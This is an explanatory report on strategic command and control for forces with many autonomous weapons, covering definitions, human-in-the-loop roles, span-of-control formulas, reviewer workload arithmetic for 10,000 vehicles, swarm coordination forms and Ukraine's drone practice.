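# Command structures and strategic control for forces with many autonomous weapon systems

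## What command and control mean at the strategic level

Command and control is the military term for the authority, people, procedures and equipment through which leaders direct armed forces. For autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them, the strategic questions are who may release ten thousand of them, under what limits, and how anyone can stop them afterwards. Skill in tactical control does not answer these questions, because tactical control concerns how a group of drones and ground robots takes an enemy position, including which machines go first, who watches the cameras and what happens when a radio link fails.

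In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position with drones and ground robots alone (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*). Local commanders could plan and run an operation of that size at the tactical level. A government with thousands of machines able to do the same without pilots would also have to settle strategic questions, such as which borders the machines may cross, what they may attack near a city, and who can recall them if a ceasefire begins.

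### The levels of war

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders set war aims, limits on the use of force and the shape of the armed forces. Commanders at the operational level plan and run campaigns across a theatre, a large region such as Eastern Europe or the western Pacific. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements.

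The level of a decision depends on its consequences and has little to do with the size of the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Steering a drone onto a parked aircraft was tactical work, but the choice to attack the bases of a nuclear power's long-range bombers was strategic because Russia's response could have changed the course of the war.

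### Command, control and the orders that carry them

Command is the legal authority to give orders to forces, with responsibility for the result. Control is the means by which a commander learns what forces are doing and corrects it. A person can have one without the other. A commander whose communications fail still has command but has lost control. An engineer at a software company who can update or disable a fleet of drones has a good deal of control over it without any legal authority to command it.

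Not everyone separates the terms so neatly. Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Command and Control in the Future*, a study for the British Ministry of Defence, found no straightforward definition and used the ministry's own description of command and control as "a dynamic and adaptive socio-technical system configured to design and execute joint action". In a socio-technical system, people and organisation are as much a part of the system as radios and software. Ellis, Lucas and colleagues, in *Command and Control in the Future*, the third paper of the same series, go further and treat command and control as a capability that a defence ministry must keep building through research, procurement, recruitment, training and changes to its own structure. This is a useful reminder that a state cannot buy control over a large autonomous force as a finished product. But the broad description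 does not distinguish authority from the means of exercising it, and disputes over who may release weapons and who answers for them depend on that distinction.

Authority passes down a chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates from the head of government to the smallest unit. Each commander may delegate part of this authority to the next level down but remains responsible for how subordinates use it. The last person in the chain fires an ordinary weapon but only activates an autonomous one, which later selects the particular target itself.

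Rules of engagement carry political limits down that chain. They are orders that set out when, where and against whom units may use force. They might forbid firing across a certain border, for example, or require approval from a higher headquarters for an attack near a hospital. A soldier interprets such a rule on the spot, but for an autonomous weapon, someone has to turn it into a setting before launch, such as a boundary on a map, a time after which the weapon must stop searching, or a list of permitted target types.

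### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon system that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it. The definition expressly covers weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a common definition. The US definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

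Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An advanced missile that homes in on a ship that an officer has chosen does not meet it. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself, arguably does.

Remotely piloted weapons are often counted as autonomous because they have no crew aboard, but a person steers them and decides when to strike. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through a live camera feed, takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They include a pilot, a sensor operator, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

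The other neighbouring category is software that only advises. It sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person accepts or rejects each proposal. The Pentagon places its current tools in this category. Bloomberg News' June 2026 article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

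Advice can become command, however. CSIS argues that the directive's definition should also cover orchestration software, which turns one order into coordinated tasks for many machines. If such a program picks a target and sends a simple drone to hit it with no person in between, the program has made the selection, and a review of the drone alone would miss it. This argument follows from the directive's wording. The paper then extends the definition to any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and it drops the test of selecting and engaging that made the original definition usable. The narrower proposal, which adds only orchestration software, is stronger, and it matters most for large forces, where software would assign the targets.

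### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the same differences by the person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the system is active. These phrases were long more common in public debate than in official documents. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. By April 2026 the phrase was in American targeting doctrine. The text that Bloomberg News reviewed describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and predicts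 a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

Ukraine's Bumblebee drone shows that a human in the loop can approve an attack yet be unable to call it off in the last seconds. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account from January 2026, describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. The navigator confirmed the target by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and the pilot then flipped a switch that handed control to the drone's software. Near the ground the drone lost all contact with both men, but it still struck the building.

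The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is an example of a system with a human on the loop. Anduril markets it as able to carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises and can intervene. The Harpy is an example of a system with a human out of the loop, because it hunts for radars after launch with no operator involved.

The Altius also shows how easily a weapon can change category without any change to its hardware. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that operators in the field still made the final decision on each target, which put a human in the loop. Standard procedure required this, rather than the technology, so an order or a software update could relax the requirement for every Altius at once.

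### Who raises forces and who employs them

Two kinds of organisation run the United States armed forces. The services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, recruit, train and equip forces. Combatant commands are joint headquarters that use forces from several services, either in a region or for a function such as transport or space. There are 11, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Orders for operations go from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commander, bypassing the service chiefs. If the United States used naval drones in the western Pacific, the Navy would have bought them and trained their crews, and the head of Indo-Pacific Command would decide on their use within limits set in Washington.

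The president can create a combatant command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Special Operations Command has its own budget and purchasing powers. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would also have "service-like authorities", in the words of Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), but such powers may require new legislation.

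Autonomous weapons make this division harder to maintain. One organisation can teach soldiers to shoot and another can tell them whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, the software partly determines the choice of target, and a service bought and tested that software years before a combatant commander receives the weapon. The commander can set an area and a time limit only if the designers provided for them.

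Other states divide responsibility for running operations and building forces differently. China's reforms of 2015 and 2016 made theatre commands responsible for fighting and the services responsible for building forces. Both answer to the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party leader chairs. Britain set up a Permanent Joint Headquarters in 1996 to run overseas operations for all its services. In many smaller states, one general staff both runs operations and builds forces.

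### How much of present use is autonomous

Most public statistics come from the war between Russia and Ukraine, and they count unmanned systems of every kind. The Korea Times reports that drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) relays a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov made the claim while calling for an "Army of Robots". The three percentages do not show a trend because they measure casualties, missions and strikes respectively. None of these figures separates piloted drones from autonomous ones. VTC News reported at the start of 2026 that drones under full human control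 remained numerous and caused most of the casualties.

The same caution applies to ground robots and long-range drones. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder reports that people steered the ground machines by remote control in a comparable all-robot operation near Kharkiv in December 2024. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. These drones have no pilot, but they don't normally select targets either, because they fly to coordinates that people enter before launch.

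Figures for drones with AI aboard are scarcer and older. Ukraine's forces bought 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to half of one per cent of the around two million drones the country made that year. Most of the software keeps a drone on a target that a person has already picked, so the share of autonomous weapons in the strict sense was even smaller. The AI-assisted share has probably risen since, because one Ukrainian company now mass-produces a guidance module for 50 to 100 dollars, but there is no public count of how much.

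Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets in this war centres on one Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find and attack targets with no radio link. CSIS first asserts that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia closest, but later in the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because a strike looks the same whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to conclude that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya's civil war, but analysts still disagree and the manufacturer denies it.

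Forecasts also differ. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 did not expect the operator to disappear even in the medium term, partly because a drone that must navigate on its own for 200 kilometres could end up threatening civilians or its own side. A month later, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. On the public record, forces already use hundreds of thousands of unmanned weapons, but no state has shown a force in which thousands of weapons select their own targets.

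### Why numbers turn settings into strategy

Discussion focuses on tactics partly because strikes produce video and statistics, while orders about when to use or withhold weapons stay secret. The Pentagon did not publish its revised targeting doctrine, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Another reason is that the practice developed from the bottom up. Delta, the Ukrainian software that tracks drones and shares what they see, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. The American directive also has senior officials review weapons for approval one system at a time, which draws attention to individual weapons.

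The effect of a technical setting depends on how many weapons use it. Suppose, for illustration, that each weapon has a one in a hundred chance of attacking something it should not. If a single weapon does so, its unit can investigate the mishap. Ten thousand weapons would make about 100 wrongful attacks, and if the errors are independent, the total will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. Now suppose the weapons share software, and the one in a hundred chance is of a fault common to them all. The average is still 100 wrongful attacks, but in 99 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the remaining case all ten thousand weapons attack the wrong thing. A government could mistake such a fault in an enemy's weapons for a deliberate offensive.

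How broadly a permitted target is defined can also become a strategic decision. American policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and Just Security finds no clear limit on how loose that group may be. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The brigade's commander and lawyers might decide, for that one attack, whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one across the area. If the same decision is made the default in the software of every swarm along a front, it determines how widely a state's forces attack, perhaps close to a neutral border.

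The need for crews has so far limited how many drones a force can use at one time. If each piloted drone needs three to six people, flying ten thousand at once would take 30,000 to 60,000 people, or somewhat fewer if teams share specialists. Commanders have to find, train and assemble those people, any of whom can refuse an order or report that something has gone wrong. Autonomous weapons loosen the limit on numbers by an amount that depends on the span of control, which is the number of machines one person can direct effectively.

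## How many autonomous systems people can direct

Span of control applies to both human subordinates and machines. Researchers have tried to calculate it for robots from how long a robot can work usefully by itself and how much of a person's time it takes when it cannot.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that a user can operate effectively at once the fan-out (FO). It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. Each robot therefore takes up the fraction IT/(NT + IT) of a person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

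FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. After helping one robot, the operator can spend a minute on each of ten others before the first needs help again. The fan-out is therefore 10/1 + 1 = 11.

Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the result to 21, but engineers cannot always do this. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting more work done. Obstacles shorten neglect time, and so does distrust, because users who doubt a robot step in early. Olsen and Goodrich also expected interaction to take more effort as robots are added, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They therefore used the term "interaction effort", most of which is thinking that cannot be timed. At some point, adding another robot does not increase the work done. Wickens,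 Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used earlier research to model an operator whose output grows more slowly with each extra vehicle and eventually falls.

### The cost of waiting

The figure of 11 assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions. They added the time a vehicle waits (WT), either in a queue behind other vehicles or because the operator has not realised that it needs attention:

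FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the robots in the example wait 1 minute on average, fan-out falls from 11 to 6. If they wait 4 minutes, it falls to 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting by having 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft on missions against air defences. Four versions of the software gave different amounts of help, from showing a table of times to automatically arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Aircraft waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice a problem. Failures to notice problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

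Waiting reduced the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. That would reduce the 11 robots in the example to about seven at best and fewer than four at worst. The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, was for operators who only had to veto attacks. Another version of the software warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough, and the researchers offered the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. Estimates from earlier simulations they reviewed ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft per operator.

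### One commander and about a hundred robots

These estimates treat every vehicle as a separate job. If one order can direct a whole group, the formula applies to groups, and the number of vehicles in each matters much less. *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that people would have to control large swarms as wholes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held six field exercises at military sites built to resemble towns.

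*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a study of one team at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Before each mission, the team assembled a plan from ready-made "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. A single swarm commander wearing a virtual-reality headset looked down on a model of the town, started the parts of the plan and issued further tactics as information came in. For each tactic, the commander could choose the vehicles or let software called the dispatcher choose nearby ones with the right equipment. On 16 November the opening plan had eight tactics, each for several vehicles, and the commander later issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty.

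On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real ground and air vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, so it reached the hundred robots of the title only with simulated vehicles. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and a meter measured noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377, or about 3 per cent, were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of a hundred robots.

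Overload depended more on things going wrong than on the size of the swarm. On 16 November the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving in front of visitors. Vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, the commander stepped in early to free them, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload in the study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team fell back on only 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not reliably separate real vehicles from simulated ones and the commander had to pick them out by hand. In the formula's terms, a fault shortens the neglect time of many vehicles at once and lengthens each interaction.

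Several features of the study limit what it shows about war. It had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and a look-up table identified each one, so nobody had to decide from a camera image whether a person was a fighter. The results therefore concern directing a swarm and don't show how many attacks one person could judge. Adams called the work a first step in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*.

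The swarm also needed people besides the one in the headset, and a force that left them out would underestimate how many people it needs. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, helpers changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and a team leader gave the commander instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a report from another OFFSET team, describes five roles: a commander, an operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff. That team's commander set objectives and revised the plan, much as a company leader would, but did not directly command the swarm.

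Swarms also change size as vehicles fail or move to other missions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy changed little when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, but fell when it grew by eight or more. After small reductions, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. The task was far simpler than running a mission, and software could do most such monitoring. Still, the result is relevant when a supervisor drops out and a colleague takes over the group, because the colleague's swarm suddenly doubles. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all purposes, since the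 limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

### A force of 10,000 vehicles

If one supervisor can direct a group of 100 vehicles, as the OFFSET study suggests under favourable conditions, a hypothetical force of 10,000 would need 100 supervisors. If each commander above them directs four or five subordinates, 20 commanders would oversee the supervisors, four would oversee those 20, and one would lead the force. That makes three layers above the supervisors and 125 people in all, compared with the 30,000 to 60,000 needed to fly as many piloted drones.

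The total is this small only if software can run each group as a unit. If each supervisor had to manage 11 vehicles individually, as in the formula's example, the force would need 910 supervisors. If each could manage only four, after allowing for waiting, it would need 2,500.

None of these people has yet approved an attack. Suppose that each vehicle asks for approval once every two hours on average and that a review takes 2 minutes. The force then produces 5,000 requests an hour, which need 10,000 minutes of work, so 167 reviewers are busy at every moment. People cannot work like this without a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent use, the force needs about 238 reviewers:

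reviewers = vehicles × requests per hour × hours per review ÷ share of time in use

The supervisors could not also review the attack requests, because a group of 100 vehicles sends 50 an hour and reviewing them would take 100 minutes. With separate reviewers, the force needs 363 people on duty, or about 1,100 across three eight-hour shifts. This is a small fraction of the number needed to crew piloted drones. A large force could therefore have a person approve every attack in ordinary hours.

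If requests rise tenfold in a surge, 50,000 arrive in an hour, but 238 reviewers working without a pause can review only 7,140. After one hour almost 43,000 requests are waiting, and a new one would take six hours to reach the front of the queue. Clearing the backlog would take another 20 hours even if requests returned to normal immediately, and most of the targets would have moved long before then.

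Chance alone would hardly ever cause such a surge. If the vehicles send their requests independently, the number of busy reviewers will usually stay within about 26 of the average of 167, and the force has 71 more reviewers than that average. Surges come from events that affect many vehicles at once, such as an enemy offensive along the whole front or a new decoy that confuses every vehicle with the same software. The force could employ 2,381 reviewers to be ready for a tenfold peak, but in ordinary hours they would be busy for 7 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell warn that boredom can reduce awareness, as overload can.

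### Which assumptions matter most

The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the number of vehicles, the rate of requests and the length of a review. The table varies one or two assumptions at a time, with reviewers busy 70 per cent of the time in every case.

| Case | Reviews per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewers needed | Reviewers needed in a tenfold peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
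| Original example | 5,000 | 2 | 238 | 2,381 |
| Each vehicle asks once a day | 417 | 2 | 20 | 198 |
| Reviews take 30 seconds | 5,000 | 0.5 | 60 | 595 |
| Reviews take 10 minutes | 5,000 | 10 | 1,190 | 11,905 |
| One review covers ten requests | 500 | 2 | 24 | 238 |
| One review covers ten requests but takes longer | 500 | 6 | 71 | 714 |
| Software settles 80 per cent, and the harder cases take longer | 1,000 | 5 | 119 | 1,190 |

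The rate of requests is the least certain of these assumptions, because it depends on how many targets the vehicles find and therefore on the enemy. Only active vehicles send requests, so a force with a third of its drones in the air would need 79 reviewers instead of 238. A rough comparison for the length of a review is the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, in which operators took 82 seconds on average to solve a problem once they had turned to the aircraft concerned. Checking for civilians near a target could take much longer. If reviews took 10 minutes, a tenfold peak in requests would require more reviewers than the force has vehicles.

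The number of reviewers needed also depends on how they are organised. The figure of 238 assumes one pool of reviewers who can take a request from anywhere. If each group of 100 vehicles had its own reviewers, two reviewers would each be busy 83 per cent of the time, so each group would need three and the force 300. Even then, if requests arrived at random and reviews varied widely in length, all three reviewers would be busy when about 30 per cent of requests arrived. A single pool copes better with this random variation, but its reviewers know less about local conditions and depend on longer communication links.

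The calculation also assumes that 238 people get through 238 times as much work as one. *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* describes a simulation built to help answer whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. On the last day of OFFSET, two commanders shared a swarm with 140 real vehicles and split the area between them. Sensors recorded only one of the commanders, who was never overloaded. But neither commander could see what the other was preparing until the order went out, and the log did not record which of them had issued it. An army would need that record to establish who had approved an attack.

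Senior commanders could become a bottleneck even with enough reviewers. *Toward Computational Modeling of C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People* (Nissen and Place, 2014) describes a way to simulate organisations in which every worker has a queue and refers difficult cases to a superior. It proposes applying this method to mixed teams of people and machines but reports no results. In the invented force, if reviewers refer one request in 20 to the 20 commanders directly above the supervisors, each commander receives 12 or 13 an hour. At five minutes each, these cases alone would fill the hour.

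### Can a person approve every attack?

The standard of meaningful human control requires people to keep real influence over each use of force. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this standard assumes people micromanage machines with little autonomy. They expect it to hold forces back as the human role moves from control to command. If the standard means approval of each attack, the arithmetic supports their objection during surges but not during ordinary hours. Defenders of human approval could also reply that armies can group requests, filter them or give approval in advance.

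Grouping targets works if they are alike. A reviewer could treat ten tanks in one column as a single decision, but ten vans in ten villages would still need ten separate decisions. The OFFSET commanders gave orders to dozens of vehicles at once, but these were largely orders to search or move, which did not require a judgement about each person an attack might harm. A careful reviewer would also spend longer on a group than on one target. If checking a group of ten takes 6 minutes instead of 2, grouping cuts the number of reviewers to 71, not 24.

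The effect of filtering depends on what the software is allowed to decide. If a filter can only reject requests, for example because the target lies outside a permitted area, a person must still approve every attack. Such a filter saves much work only if many requests break the rules. A filter that approves the easy cases can save more, but then people no longer approve every attack, and they are left with the hard cases. If software decides 80 per cent of requests and people take 5 minutes to review each of the rest, the force still needs half as many reviewers as before. An error in the filter would also affect every vehicle that relies on it.

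Letting attacks go ahead unless someone objects, as in the most automated version of the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, seems to save the most time. But a reviewer who needs 2 minutes to check a request cannot finish within a 30-second veto period. Even with unlimited time for each veto, 238 reviewers could examine only 14 per cent of the requests in a tenfold peak, and the other 86 per cent would go ahead unchecked. If attacks needed prior approval, those requests would lapse instead. The force would lose military opportunities, some of them perhaps urgent, but no attack would go ahead because there were too few reviewers to check it.

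Approval in advance shortens the queue most, because commanders set limits on area, time and type of target before launch and the vehicles send requests only for cases outside those limits. If one request in ten still needed a person, the original 238 reviewers could handle a tenfold peak. But the vehicles would have to identify the exceptions correctly. If a vehicle misclassified an ambulance as a permitted type of truck, it would send no request, and reviewers would not know there was anything to check, even at full staffing.

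## Central, hierarchical and distributed command

Setting limits before launch moves many decisions earlier and often to a higher headquarters. A state therefore has to allocate decision rights, each of which gives a named person, unit or machine the authority to make a given kind of decision. In a force of ten thousand autonomous weapons, a defence minister might decide which regions the weapons may enter, a corps commander how many go to each sector, and a supervisor which area a group searches first. Each weapon would then select the vehicle it attacks. Moving any of these decisions up or down the chain changes how fast the force reacts and how much it depends on communications.

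### Who decides, who interacts and who knows

*Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015), a briefing for a Pentagon study of autonomy, describes command arrangements by who holds decision rights, who interacts with whom, and who has which information. In a traditional hierarchy, senior commanders delegate few decisions, subordinates communicate along prescribed lines, and people receive only the information they need to know. In the "edge" approach, at the other extreme, units share decision rights and information widely and can deal directly with one another.

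The three dimensions can vary separately. A brigade might see the same live map as the general staff but need permission for every strike, so it has the information without the decision right. An autonomous weapon that loses its radio link keeps the decision right, so it can still attack, but it cannot receive news of a ceasefire.

Alberts and Conley treat autonomy as a delegation of decision rights within a commander's intent, whether to a person, a robot or software. With this definition, an analyst can list which decisions have been delegated instead of asking the vaguer question of how autonomous a force is. But the definition overlooks an important difference, which is that a lieutenant, unlike a drone, can be held accountable for how he uses those rights.

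A simulation in the briefing shows that reorganizing a staff can improve its work without better sensors or weapons. Analysts on a simulated targeting staff first received their files by email under a fixed division of work, and boards approved targets on a set timetable. The researchers then moved the files to a shared folder, gave work to whoever had time, and let priority targets go for approval as soon as they were ready. Preparation took less time, and the workload evened out.

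Alberts and Conley conclude that no single approach suits every mission. They also warn that the arrangement in use may differ from the one commanders intended. For example, a headquarters might plan to approve every attack, but if jamming cuts its links to its weapons, they must either stop or act on whatever authority they already have.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Software also has to divide the work within a group of machines. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Paul Scharre of CNAS listed four ways to do this:

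- Under central control, every vehicle sends its observations to one planner, which gives each vehicle a task.
- Under hierarchical control, squad-level software directs a few vehicles and takes its own orders from a higher level.
- In coordination by consensus, vehicles communicate with one another and settle on a plan by voting or by auction. In an auction, the vehicle that can do a task at the lowest cost might win it.
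- In emergent coordination, each vehicle reacts to what the others do, as birds in a flock do, and the behaviour of the whole group results from these reactions.

These forms need very different amounts of communication. In a centrally controlled force of 10,000 vehicles, the planner needs 10,000 links. If the force has 100 groups of 100, each group leader needs 100 links to its vehicles and one to the centre. Consensus would take almost 50 million links if every vehicle had to communicate directly with every other, but only 30,000 short ones if each communicated with six neighbours. Emergent coordination can work without radio messages if the vehicles can observe one another.

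If the enemy destroys the only central planner, all 10,000 vehicles lose their direction, whereas destroying one group leader affects only 100 vehicles, or 1 per cent of the force.

| Form | Bandwidth | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | High, with all data going to one place | Finds a good overall plan quickly but reacts slowly to local surprises | High | Low, because everything depends on the centre |
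| Hierarchical | High, but shared among group leaders | Plans fairly quickly, and leaders can react locally | Fairly high | Moderate, because losing a leader affects one group |
| Consensus | Low | Needs time for voting or bidding | Moderate | High |
| Emergent | None for direct messages | Reacts at once but may take many rounds to find a good overall solution | Low | High, and jamming has no messages to block |

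Speed here can refer to planning or to reaction. A planner with all the data can quickly find a good plan for the whole force, while a vehicle that reacts to its surroundings does not have to wait for a plan. CNAS gives no measurements, so the table shows only the direction of each trade-off, and the middle rankings are inferences from how each form works.

CNAS uses the Normandy landings of 1944 to illustrate the strength of distributed control. Scattered airdrops wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter small groups of paratroopers all around them. The paratroopers could work from guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". The example supports the claim that distributed control is resilient, but it's a poor model for instructing machines, because an autonomous weapon would need an explicit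 exception for French farmers that a paratrooper understood without being told.

A force can combine central, hierarchical and distributed command. For example, a headquarters might assign search areas to groups of vehicles, which divide them by auction, while people keep the right to approve attacks. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, records some experts' objection that people could not exercise meaningful control over a swarm if its behaviour was inherently unpredictable. Combining the forms partly answers this objection, which is strong if the swarm's targets are unpredictable but much weaker if only its routes and search patterns are.

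Armed forces already differ in how much they centralise command. UNIDIR notes that air forces often centralise control more than armies do, partly because they have fewer assets. Russian commanders develop courses of action themselves, a task that other armies leave to the staff. Indian doctrine combines central intent with decentralised execution. Cheap drones make aircraft less scarce, which weakens one reason for central control of air power, but airspace and radio frequencies remain scarce and someone still has to allocate them.

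### When decisions move up and when they move down

For much of modern military history, distance and poor communications forced commanders to delegate. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue that modern networks remove this need and so endanger mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. If everyone from a squad to a combatant command sees the same picture of the battlefield, political leaders and senior commanders can direct individual units themselves.

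Leaders may also bypass the operational level and the experienced staff who would normally advise them. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that AI recommendations would encourage this, because leaders might treat the software as an oracle. They also see a graver risk that leaders may find it easier to start a war pre-emptively if it appears to put few of their country's own soldiers in danger.

Their historical evidence is mixed. Germany's 7th Panzer Division had freedom of action in 1940, when higher headquarters lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003, networks let the entire chain of command watch the US 1st Marine Division advance through Iraq. This made interference possible, but the division commander's superiors chose to leave him free to act. Afghanistan is a better example of centralisation, because a theatre commander often had to approve targets even for squad and platoon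 operations. Central approval may still have been reasonable, since one strike that killed civilians could damage the whole campaign.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to take this further. They use a standard model of decision-making as a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. They predict that machines will transform observation, orientation and action, while leaders centralise the decision phase to cope with short warning times and dispersed forces.

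But speed can also move decisions to lower levels of command. A defender with ten seconds to respond to an incoming drone has no time to get orders from a minister in the capital. Distributed control also keeps working when communication links fail. For this reason, a CNAS report on command and information (2021) recommends that American forces learn to fight with degraded networks and stop trying to regain information dominance.

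The number of decisions limits central control too. The hypothetical force of 10,000 vehicles produces 5,000 requests to attack an hour, or 120,000 a day. A minister who spent five minutes on each request, 12 hours a day, would decide 144 of them daily, or about one in 830.

Overcentralisation is most likely when decisions are few, there is time to make them and communications are good, as with a planned strike on a prominent target. Decisions move down the chain of command when many arise at once, time is short or the enemy jams the network. In a large autonomous force, control can move up and down at the same time. Political leaders might set detailed limits for every weapon before a battle, and the weapons would then apply those limits within seconds. Brigade and division commanders would lose influence to both the leaders and the weapons. This kind of central control could be harder to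 correct than a minister's interference by video link, because a weapon, unlike a lieutenant, cannot question an order that makes no sense in the situation it faces.

### Ukraine's points scheme

A government can also steer units without telling them what to attack. Under Ukraine's points scheme, a unit uploads video of a strike, and officials verify the result and award points according to the type of target. The unit can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. The centre sets the rewards, while units choose their own actions and equipment. People pilot most of the drones involved, so this is a way of commanding human units, but it is also relevant to autonomous forces.

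The centre can change priorities by changing the rewards. Ukraine did this in 2025, when it increased the points for hitting infantry as Russia relied more on small groups of soldiers. The government also learns from units' purchases what equipment they want, which a central planner might take months to discover.

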